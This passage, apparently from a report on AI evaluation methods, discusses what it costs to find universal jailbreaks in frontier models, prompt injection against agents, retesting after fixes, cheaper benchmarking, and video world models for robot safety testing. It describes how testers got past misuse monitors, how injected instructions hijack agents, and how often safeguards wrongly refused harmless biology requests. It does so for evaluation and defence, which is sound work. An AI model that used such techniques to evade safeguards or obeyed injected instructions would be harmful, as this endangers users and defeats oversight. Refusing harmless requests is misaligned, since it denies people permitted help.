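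The low and high prices in the table also come from different calculations. The calculation behind the 14,200-dollar price assumes that the attacker confirms each jailbreak on about 100 requests, and it gives less weight to near-copies of the same jailbreak. Excluding biology, a jailbreak costs 102 to 206 dollars on Grok and 307 to 581 on Gemini by this stricter method. The stronger models are then at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini. Dividing 14,200 by 58 gives a factor of 245, which overstates what the data show. For Grok's cyber domain alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives a price of 24 dollars, while the stricter method gives 206. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

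Errors by the automated grader also affect the counts. FAR.AI compared it with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the grader missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole reason, because the expert's attacks included ten such jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The grader evidently misses less for some attacks than for others. The human-checked sample contained no successful attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the grader's miss rate on them is unknown.

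### What zero successes mean

When 1,000 random attacks all fail, attacks assembled in the same way probably succeed less than 0.3% of the time. But the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even a success rate just under 0.3% could leave about 300,000 combinations that work, and an attacker needs only one of them.

The bound is even less informative about skilled attackers. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks 12 and 26 times as often as the random ones, respectively. The same expert's 500 attacks all failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reassuring, but one person's choices aren't a random sample of what experts might try, so we can't use those 500 failures to calculate a failure rate for the next expert.

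FAR.AI also limited its tests to fixed attacks in a chat, with no agents. It excluded methods that adapt to the model's replies because they cost too much to run on a large scale. One such method, which UK AISI had published in February 2026, automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, AISI tested it in rounds, reporting jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix. OpenAI states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some of them let an agent complete long hacking tasks. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the week after OpenAI published this and found none. The two results are compatible because AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse and see in real time when its attacks were flagged, which a real attacker can't do. OpenAI had also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI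 reported by the time the model launched, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Claude Fable 5 had a comparable history. The US government restricted access to it in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cyber jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic redeployed the model on 1 July, after the problem was addressed. FAR.AI's test began about two weeks later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the June jailbreak alleged and narrow, so it might not have met FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak anyway.

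Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has an interest in this kind of testing, but his organisation calls the finding "not a certificate of safety" and argues that the price is still useful for comparing models. That seems right to me, because all four models faced the same attacks and the ranking held when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the price. The expert also did best in the domains where random search had done best, with a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. So cheap random search appears to be a reasonable guide to where a skilled attacker would get through, at least on models it can break. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, which uses a different set of attacks, also gave the successor to Grok 4.3 the lowest security score on its leaderboard.

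The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also includes the difficulty of finding a jailbreak in a draft rating system. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that ease of discovery is one of four scores, along with ease of deployment, the range of tasks a jailbreak opens up and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The last score counts the most. A jailbreak that costs 58 dollars matters little if it yields only what a search engine would. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were accurate.

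A low cost to break a model is stronger evidence of weakness than a high cost is of security. FAR.AI showed that somebody with its tools can break Grok for $58, and a better method could only reduce that. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound only for attackers who use the same random search, and a team like AISI's might break the model in a few hours.

### Agents give attackers more ways in

An attacker who wants to misuse a chatbot has to get past its safeguards with a message. An agent also reads web pages, emails and files, where an attacker can hide instructions. This is called prompt injection, and the victim is usually the agent's own user. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results from December 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the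 time.

Results for a single model also depend on who wrote the attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of the injection attempts in OpenAI's automated test. If every attempt had the same 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker it uses in its test, which may explain part of the difference. Testers can reduce this problem by holding some attackers back from training, as OpenAI did for half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks.

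Long conversations and memory give testers more possible attacks to search because the order of events matters. A user can change the context gradually, as in the romance-scam test that Business Standard described. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, testers also have to consider instructions that enter its memory one day and take effect on another. With 10 possible moves at each turn, there are 10 possible attacks in a single message and 100,000 in a five-turn conversation.

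Each attempt also costs more when the target is an agent. FAR.AI could afford 240,000 first-round attempts because each was a short chat. AISI paid an average of $10 per hacking run, and at that price 240,000 agent runs would cost $2.4 million. When outside testers report a cyber jailbreak, OpenAI first tries it on a small set of hacking tasks and runs the full set only if the jailbreak looks promising. This saves money but can miss an attack that works only late in a long run.

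### Why a fix means testing again

A fix may block the reported attack but not a slight variation of it, as AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. It may also be missing from the released product. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

New models need testing again for the same reason. When SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the ten biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found stopped working, but the new model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the old one in the other four domains. More capable models aren't reliably more secure. In the data Davies presented, capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

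OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two kinds of retest. Regression tests repeat all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which takes little work because the attacks already exist. A new round of red-teaming looks for attacks that nobody has tried. The regression tests on Astra found no significant problems, but the new round found jailbreaks that a developer running only regression tests would have missed.

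Testers also have to check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse too much. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also left 4.7% of the harmless ones unanswered, nearly five times Sol's 1%.

### When to stop

Nobody can try every attack, so testers need some other reason to stop. Stopping after the first round that finds nothing is unreliable because it amounts to repeating a test until the system passes. If each round has a 70% chance of finding a jailbreak, and the fixes between rounds don't make the next one any harder to find, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five rounds will find nothing.

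It is better to decide in advance who the testers are, what they can see, and how many hours and how much computing they get, and then to use all of that time and computing whatever they find. A developer could report, for instance, that five specialists who could read the monitor's reasoning found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours. Readers can compare that effort with what the attackers they worry about could do. If a criminal group could plausibly spend 100,000 dollars, a 10,000-dollar search is too small even if it finds nothing. When testers make repeated attempts, they should also report the success rate for each number of attempts, as OpenAI does for its multi-turn attacks on Astra.

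Testers who only want to know whether an attacker can get past a safeguard can stop early, once they confirm one jailbreak. After the developer fixes the safeguard, testers have to start the planned effort again, because they spent the earlier hours testing a different system.

Developers have reason to keep red-teaming a model after release, because far more people can then attack it. OpenAI planned to run its automated search continuously after it released GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, AISI's work on the company's biological safeguards also isn't tied to a single launch. Part of the cost of red-teaming therefore continues for as long as the product is available.

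## Can fewer or shorter runs give the same answer?

Evaluators who run the same benchmark on successive agents collect records of which tasks each agent passed. They can use these records to shorten the next agent's test, for example by leaving out tasks that reveal little or by stopping a run once its result looks certain. A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better can often leave out more than half of the tasks. A tester who has to show that an agent stays below a limit on harm can cut much less of the testing.

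### Shrinking a set of questions

HELM, a collection of language-model tests that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Perlitz and colleagues later found that HELM could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another team cut MMLU, an exam with 14,000 questions, to 100 questions and could estimate a model's score on the full exam with an error of about 2%. If the 100 questions were chosen at random, the typical error for a model that scores 50% would be about 4 points.

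The team chose the 100 questions using item response theory, which exam designers developed for testing people. In its common form, the theory describes each question by its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*, and each test-taker by an ability *θ*. The chance of a correct answer is

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of a task's length as the task's difficulty.

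The information that one answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when *p* is 50%. One question at 50% gives about as much information as 5 questions at 95%, or 25 at 99%. If an exam has many very easy and very hard questions, evaluators can therefore remove most of them with little effect on the ranking.

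*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) treats choosing which questions to keep as an ordinary statistical problem. Its method selects questions that predict the full score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression to their results. When keeping 5% to 15% of the original questions, it chose more consistent sets than competing methods did.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

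Agent benchmarks can be made only about 2 to 3.5 times smaller before the ranking of agents gets worse. One reason is that they are small to begin with. Cutting MMLU to a hundredth of its size leaves 140 questions, while the same cut to a 50-task benchmark would leave half a task. Agent tasks also have less in common with each other. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that the average correlation between agents' results on different tasks was 0.30 on TerminalBench and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, so results on one web task are almost no help in predicting results on another.

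Results also vary from run to run, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard for an agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports no general way to shrink benchmarks in which every task involves training a model, such as MLE-bench.

The figure of 2 to 3.5 times comes from a rule in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The paper tests the rule on TerminalBench and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In each test, some agents were held back, tasks were chosen using only the other agents' results, and the held-back agents' rankings were then checked.

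On seven of the eight benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 or more with the full-benchmark rankings. This saved about $447 for a typical agent across the six benchmarks with published prices. Random subsets of the same size did well on average, but an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54. Keeping only the hardest tasks worked worst, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them.

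The rule preserved rankings much better than scores. Predictions from the chosen tasks explained up to 90% of the variation in agents' full scores when the test held back one agent at a time, but at most 65% when it held back a whole scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, with a whole scaffold held back, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, although the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90.

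Somebody also has to run 5 to 10 agents on the full benchmark before the rule is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. The rule failed on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. A sudden jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks out of date, since tasks that half of last year's agents passed may be easy for this year's best agent, which is usually the one safety testers care about most.

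### Estimating an average or finding failures

A new or private benchmark has no past results to guide the choice of tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 ways to choose tasks from their descriptions alone, along with random choice and a version of the mid-difficulty rule. It uses published results from ten benchmarks to check each subset's score against the full benchmark's without running any agents.

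One of their methods, category partition, sorts tasks into groups by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message. It then takes one task from each group in turn. Running the agent GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225. The agent passed 72% of the 100 tasks, compared with 72.8% of the full set.

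That result was better than usual. The table gives the median over 13 agents on the same benchmark. The judge in the last row is a language model that rates several aspects of each task's difficulty so testers can run the hardest tasks first.

| Tasks run | Cost (dollars) | Error in success rate (points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 225 | 0 | 136 |
| 100 at random | 45 | 3.3 | 27 |
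| 100 by category partition | 47 | 1.8 | 29 |
| 100 of middle difficulty | 63 | 12.6 | 40 |
| 100 rated hardest by the judge | 80 | 25.8 | 53 |

The judge found almost twice as many failures as random choice but, as expected, gave by far the worst estimate of the average, because a sample of hard tasks can't represent the whole benchmark. The mid-difficulty rule also estimated the average badly, partly because Asgari and colleagues used the raw success rate on the chosen tasks, while *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends using a regression to convert that rate into an estimate of the average.

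The judge's advantage nearly disappears when measured in dollars instead of tasks. Hard tasks take longer, so finding each failure cost about $1.50 with the judge and $1.64 with random choice. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the judge was more expensive, at about $2.35 per failure compared with $1.95. The judge is still useful to a team that wants to see many failures quickly or can run only a fixed number of tasks. But these failures were all tasks the agent couldn't complete, and the study doesn't test whether a judge can predict which tasks will lead an agent to do harm.

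No method of estimating the average was the most accurate on every benchmark. Category partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten, but on USACO, a set of programming contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. A tester without evidence about a particular benchmark can reasonably choose at random, since that at least gives an unbiased estimate with a known margin of error.

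All these errors are relative to the score on the full benchmark, which is only a sample of possible tasks. If an agent passes 72.8% of 500 tasks, the margin of error for its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind is about 4 points. If the test uses only 100 random tasks, the margin is about 9 points.

### Stopping when the result looks certain

Using fewer tasks does not reduce the cost of each run. In EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues instead try to end each run as soon as its result is predictable. They describe an agent that spent 45 steps on a software repair. It made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing.

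EarlyEval uses two small programs called classifiers, one to estimate the chance that a run will succeed and the other to estimate the chance that it will fail. They base their estimates on features such as how often the agent repeats itself, which errors it has encountered, and how its actions compare with a known solution, if there is one. After each step, if either probability passes a preset threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

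Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 21,000 past runs from three benchmarks and tested them on agents that were not in the training data. With a threshold of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those correctly. This saved 26% of all steps and 33% of the tokens read. The token saving was larger because the model rereads the record of the run at each step, and the record is longest in the last steps. Agents' success rates changed by an average of 1.1 points, and the ranking of the 16 agents stayed almost the same. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but increased the average change to 4.1 points.

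EarlyEval's predictions were worse with an unfamiliar scaffold. On TerminalBench, when the training data included no runs with the tested scaffold, it saved about 18% of steps, with an average change of 2 points. Nearly a third of the runs it marked as successful would have failed.

In principle, a tester could combine early stopping with a smaller set of tasks. If the two savings were independent, leaving out 58% of the tasks and 26% of the steps would cut the cost by about 69%. The real saving is probably smaller, because results are likely to be hardest to predict on tasks that half of all agents fail.

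### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a new model's score on an agent benchmark without running it as an agent. The method starts with about 60,000 questions from 19 cheap benchmarks, on subjects such as logic, following instructions and writing short programs. For each agent benchmark, it selects 100 questions, favouring those on which past models' results best match their agent scores and those that capture the main differences between models in general. A regression then converts the new model's answers into a predicted agent score.

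The test covered 14 models and four agent benchmarks, leaving out one model at a time. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ranked 84% of model pairs correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

The average error makes the method look better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the method put 21% of pairs of models in the wrong order. This is probably because the models' real scores were close together, in which case even a crude guess would have a small error.

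The chosen questions also don't necessarily test the skills the agent uses. About 65 of the 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified involve images, although the benchmark consists of repairing code from text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions happen to separate current models well. A developer could improve a model's coding without changing its answers to visual puzzles, and the prediction would not reflect the improvement. They acknowledge that errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones used for calibration, and they recommend periodically updating the set of calibration models.

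### Sharing the records

These methods depend on detailed records from earlier runs, which few benchmarks publish. The mid-difficulty rule requires a record of which agent passed which task, and EarlyEval requires whole transcripts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with one row for each combination of agent and task, which costs almost nothing because they already have the data.

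Records also save money directly when someone else has already run the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer, a university group and an auditor each paying for much the same runs. Its remedy is Every Eval Ever, a shared format with software that converts logs from common evaluation tools, including AISI's Inspect. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. I doubt this, because using every result twice halves the bill, while the mid-difficulty rule alone typically removes 58% of the tasks. But reuse adds no error, as long as the second group needs results for the same configuration.

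Researchers can also predict missing results from incomplete records. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its published scores on others. It estimates how reliable each prediction is partly from how much different prediction methods disagree. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions from past models' stored answers, even when those models answered different questions.

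Safety testers can make less use of shared records than most other testers can. An unreleased model has no public records, and a government that wants an independent check can't rely on the developer's own runs. Publishing transcripts of dangerous tasks could also help attackers.

### Correcting a cheap measurement with real runs

A prediction or a simulator may be wrong in the same direction every time. A tester can correct for this by making some real runs and comparing the two. Suppose the tester chooses *n* cases at random and makes a real run on each. They also take a cheap measurement, such as a simulated run, on those *n* cases and on *N* others. The combined estimate is

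> estimate = mean of the real runs + w × (cheap mean over the N other cases − cheap mean over the n paired cases)

where *w* is a weight that the tester chooses. If the cheap results on the paired cases are better than on the others, the paired cases were probably easy, so the formula lowers the estimate. A simulator that makes every result 20 points too high does no harm, because the 20 points appear in both cheap means and cancel out.

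In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 60% of 50 real runs. In the simulator, it succeeds in 70% of the same 50 cases and 64% of 450 others. With a weight of 0.72, the estimated real success rate is 60 + 0.72 × (64 − 70), or about 55.7%.

To find the best weight, let σ_Y and σ_X be the standard deviations of the real and cheap results, and *ρ* the correlation between them. If *N* is so large that the cheap mean over the other cases has almost no error, the variance of the estimate is

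> (σ_Y² − 2wρσ_Xσ_Y + w²σ_X²) / n

This is lowest when w = ρσ_Y / σ_X. Putting that weight back into the formula gives

> lowest variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_Y² / n

With real runs alone, the variance is σ_Y² / n. Adding the cheap measurements multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ², so the *n* real runs give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) real runs alone. When *N* is limited, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that both the best weight and the ρ² in the variance must be multiplied by N / (N + n). The weight of 0.72 in the example is 0.8 × 450/500, which is the best weight if the correlation is 0.8 and both kinds of result have the same variance.

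| Correlation between paired runs | What 50 real runs are worth with 450 other cheap runs | With unlimited cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 118 | 139 |
| 0.95 | 266 | 513 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 500 cheap runs save 68 real ones. If a real run costs $10 and a cheap one 10 cents, the tester spends $50 to save $680. At a correlation of 0.3, the same $50 saves about $40.

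Statisticians call this method control variates. Prediction-powered inference is a similar method that, in its basic form, fixes the weight at 1. If the two kinds of result vary equally, a weight of 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the estimate is worse than one based on the real runs alone.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to question sets. Its method predicts a new model's answer to every question from past models' results, then asks some of the questions and uses the differences between the predicted and actual answers to correct the average. It favors questions that are likely to be most informative and gives them less weight to compensate. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes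 worked better than their more elaborate rules.

### Individual runs, not averages

The correlation in the formula is between the results of the real test and the substitute test on the same case. Researchers who promote a simulator often report the correlation between systems' average scores instead. A simulator could have every robot succeed exactly as often as it does in reality, but on unrelated cases. The averages would match perfectly, so the simulator would be excellent for ranking robots, but the correlation between individual runs would be zero and the formula would give no improvement. PACE's correlation of 0.81 also compares whole models, so putting it into the formula would not show that 50 agent runs are as informative as 145.

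Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between real and simulated robot trials in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot arm tried to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the researchers recreated each object and starting position in a hand-built physics simulator. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and adding simulated trials to 60 real results reduced the real testing needed by just over 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

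Without one difficult starting position, the general policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The policy succeeded on most objects from the remaining positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures.

With the best weight, a correlation of 0.72 should reduce the number of real trials needed by about half. Badithela and colleagues got a smaller reduction, partly because they fixed the weight at 1 and used wider intervals that are valid even for small samples. In their simulated checks, the ordinary control-variate intervals could miss the true value more often than they should. A tester with only 50 real runs has to estimate the correlation from those runs, and can easily become overconfident.

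Luo and colleagues got one better result and one worse. For a self-driving car at intersections, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle in 138 real drives and in simulated versions rebuilt from the recordings. The correlation between the two was above 0.9, and adding 781 more simulated drives made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and simulation reduced the variance by only 0.3%.

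They then used 50 of the robot's 200 real trials to learn how to convert simulated results into real ones, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 other trials would give as precise a result as 200 ordinary ones. Adding the 50 trials used for learning brings the total to 195, only 5 fewer than 200.

Randomness in the agent's own behaviour also limits the correlation. If task difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller's example, even a cheap test that gave each task's exact success rate would have a correlation of only 0.58 with single real runs. Adding that test to 50 real runs would therefore give no more precision than 75 real runs alone. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated runs around each starting position and, for the tomato policy, five real trials per object.

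### Rankings, limits and rare failures

Most of these methods work better for ranking agents than for testing them against a safety threshold. An error that all agents share leaves their order unchanged but can put one of them on the wrong side of the threshold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore advises against using the mid-difficulty rule for claims about absolute ability, and Shi and colleagues recommend complete runs for final scores.

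Methods that learn from past agents are also least reliable when a new agent does something its predecessors couldn't. The mid-difficulty rule drops any task that no agent has completed, although the first success on such a task may be what a capability evaluation is meant to detect. EarlyEval can also miss successes. At the 95% threshold on SWE-bench Verified, it recorded about 1 run in 200 as a failure when the run would have succeeded. Such errors hardly affect an average, but one success can be enough to show that an agent can carry out an attack. The error rate could be higher for new models that recover from mistakes after which older ones gave up. Evaluators who stop a run early also miss anything harmful the agent would have done in the remaining steps.

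Combining cheap and real runs avoids much of this bias, but it is a poor way to measure rare failures. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, 50 real runs will almost certainly contain no failures, so the tester can't estimate the correlation between cheap and real results. Even a very good cheap test would add little. If it flagged every case in which the agent will fail, plus ten harmless cases for each of those, the correlation would be only about 0.3, and 50 real runs would give about the same precision as 55 without the cheap test. The tester would do better to make most of the real runs on flagged cases and weight the results, as in importance sampling.

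## Can video world models replace real trials of robots and cars?

Badithela and colleagues had to rebuild each object in a physics simulator before they could run a simulated trial. A video world model can instead take the robot's intended movements and a photograph of the scene, and generate a video of what would happen next. Developers use such models to compare robot policies and to look for dangerous behaviour without putting a robot or a person at risk. The best models rank policies in nearly the right order, but they are much less reliable at showing which runs fail and how.

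### A robot inside a generated video

A simulated run starts with a real image from each of the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl. The policy chooses its next movements, perhaps a second's worth. The world model generates the frames that should follow from them, and the policy treats the newest frame as its next camera image. This repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

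In a hand-built physics simulator, engineers specify the shape, weight and friction of every object, and a program calculates how the objects move. The program records where each object is at all times, so it can score a run without analyzing video. But soft materials and people are hard to simulate this way, and making the simulated camera images realistic enough can take experts months.

Replaying a recording from a real robot is cheaper and looks realistic, but it shows only the results of the robot's original movements. If the tested policy reaches left where the recorded robot reached right, the recording can't show what would have happened. Researchers sometimes feed recorded movements into a world model instead. This tests whether the model predicts the results of those movements, but not whether a policy would respond to generated images as it does to real ones.

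Real trials are expensive mainly because somebody has to supervise the robot and put the objects back. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes each. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $2 a trial, excluding the cost of the robot.

### Google DeepMind's 1,600 real trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares how robot policies perform in a video world model with how they perform on real hardware. The researchers built the model by training Google's video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings. It generates the views from the robot's four cameras as one tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent with each other.

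The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

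The simulator accurately ranked the eight versions by how well they performed in reality. But its success rates were lower than the real ones, so a developer couldn't use them directly to decide whether a policy met a fixed standard.

The team then tested conditions that were absent from the policies' training. An image editor changed the overhead picture of a scene, and a second version of Veo generated the other three views. The edits put a coloured cloth in the background, added a small or large distracting soft toy, or gave the robot an unfamiliar object to handle. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props as closely as they could. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and an unfamiliar object most. The videos suggested that unfamiliar objects caused trouble because the policy reached for familiar ones instead,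 such as a banana when it was told to pick up a pink brush.

Simulated and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86. If that figure comes from only four data points, one for each kind of change, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to almost 1, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. The study also reports the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious ranking errors are. For each condition, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator put in the wrong order with it, then averages these gaps. A value of 0 means a perfect order. The result here was 0.06, the same as if the simulator had swapped two of four conditions whose real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

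#### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes for red-team testing. With help from a language model, they selected scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the only way to tell whether the robot would be safe was to let it act. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was to grab the block quickly. The simulated robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

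Searching for failures is a good use for an imperfect simulator, because once a real robot repeats a failure, the simulator's overall accuracy no longer matters. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, since the simulator could have missed the danger. The study gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how many simulated dangers were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed.

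The researchers list several other limits. The model simulates contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video an object appears from nowhere. It can't yet generate consistent views from several cameras for a minute or more, which rules out many household tasks. People also had to score every video.

### A robot leaderboard for $250

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated the scoring and extended the runs to 30 seconds. They compared their results with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials at many sites. They ran eight policies in the world model, starting from the first images of RoboArena trials, and GPT-4o scored the videos from 0 to 5. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard.

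All 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on an H100 GPU. At $2.50 an hour, that is $250, or 6 cents a run. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite, the same number of real trials would take about 167 hours of human work, which would cost about $8,400 at $50 an hour. The $250 doesn't include GPT-4o's fees or the cost of training the world model.

The correlation depends partly on how the judge scores the runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a six-level scale, the correlation was 0.944. When the judge scored only success or failure, it was 0.876 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.901 with GPT-4o. The six-level scale works better because it separates the policy's mistakes from the simulator's. If the video breaks down just as the robot touches the right object, the policy still gets 3 points. This is reasonable for ranking policies, since reaching the right object is a sign of skill, but the score doesn't show whether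 the robot would have held on to the object. For a tester who needs a success rate, the lower correlations are the relevant ones.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like mine tunnels, spacecraft and other extreme places. Scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which the researchers take as a sign that the method could assess robots before they go to such places. I don't think the correlation supports this, because the leaderboard contains no trials in mine tunnels. It shows that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed. If a real tunnel affected some policies more than others, an accurate simulator would have produced a lower correlation.

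### When the averages agree and the runs don't

The correlation of 0.989 is based on only eight policies, but it stays above 0.93 even with a generous allowance for sampling error. The main problem is that a simulator can achieve a high correlation and still make errors that matter for the decision at hand.

Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, give an example. They ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in a physics simulator and in two video world models. One of these was a publicly released video generator adapted to the tasks, which served as a baseline. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the physics simulator, but it was too pessimistic about the best policies:

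| Success in the physics simulator | Baseline's error (points) | Success in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | −12.0 | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | −12.7 | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | −18.3 | 66.7% |

The best of the three policies looked like the worst, so a developer choosing which version to release would have picked the wrong one. PrimeSim itself ranked all eight policies correctly and was never off by more than 7 points. Both models were compared with a physics simulator, though, and Davies and colleagues say they haven't yet shown that PrimeSim can replace trials on real robots.

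Overrating a policy can lead developers to deploy an unsafe robot, while underrating one may lead them to discard a good policy. World models trained mostly on recordings of successful demonstrations tend to overrate policies. In those recordings, an object nearly always rises when a gripper closes around it and lifts. A model can learn this pattern so well that its video shows the object rising even when the gripper has missed.

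In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these invented successes. They recorded the movements of four policies in 240 trials simulated with a physics engine, then replayed the movements in their own world model and in an earlier one called Ctrl-World. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged the outcomes. I calculated the last row from the published counts.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
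|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Overall success rate (true rate 40.0%) | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Runs with the wrong outcome | 39 | 23 |
| Correlation between individual runs | 0.67 | 0.80 |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right, but its videos show the wrong outcome for nearly one run in ten. The rate is accurate because the failures shown as successes roughly cancel out the successes shown as failures. These errors might not cancel out on a different set of tasks, and even here a safety tester who relied on the videos would have missed 12 of the 144 failures.

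To reduce invented successes, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, then had the model generate videos from them. Nobody knew what would really have happened, but people could spot impossible events, such as an object hanging in the air. The team trained a second model to recognise such events and used its scores to improve the video model. In a test with altered movements, the share of videos with a physically implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

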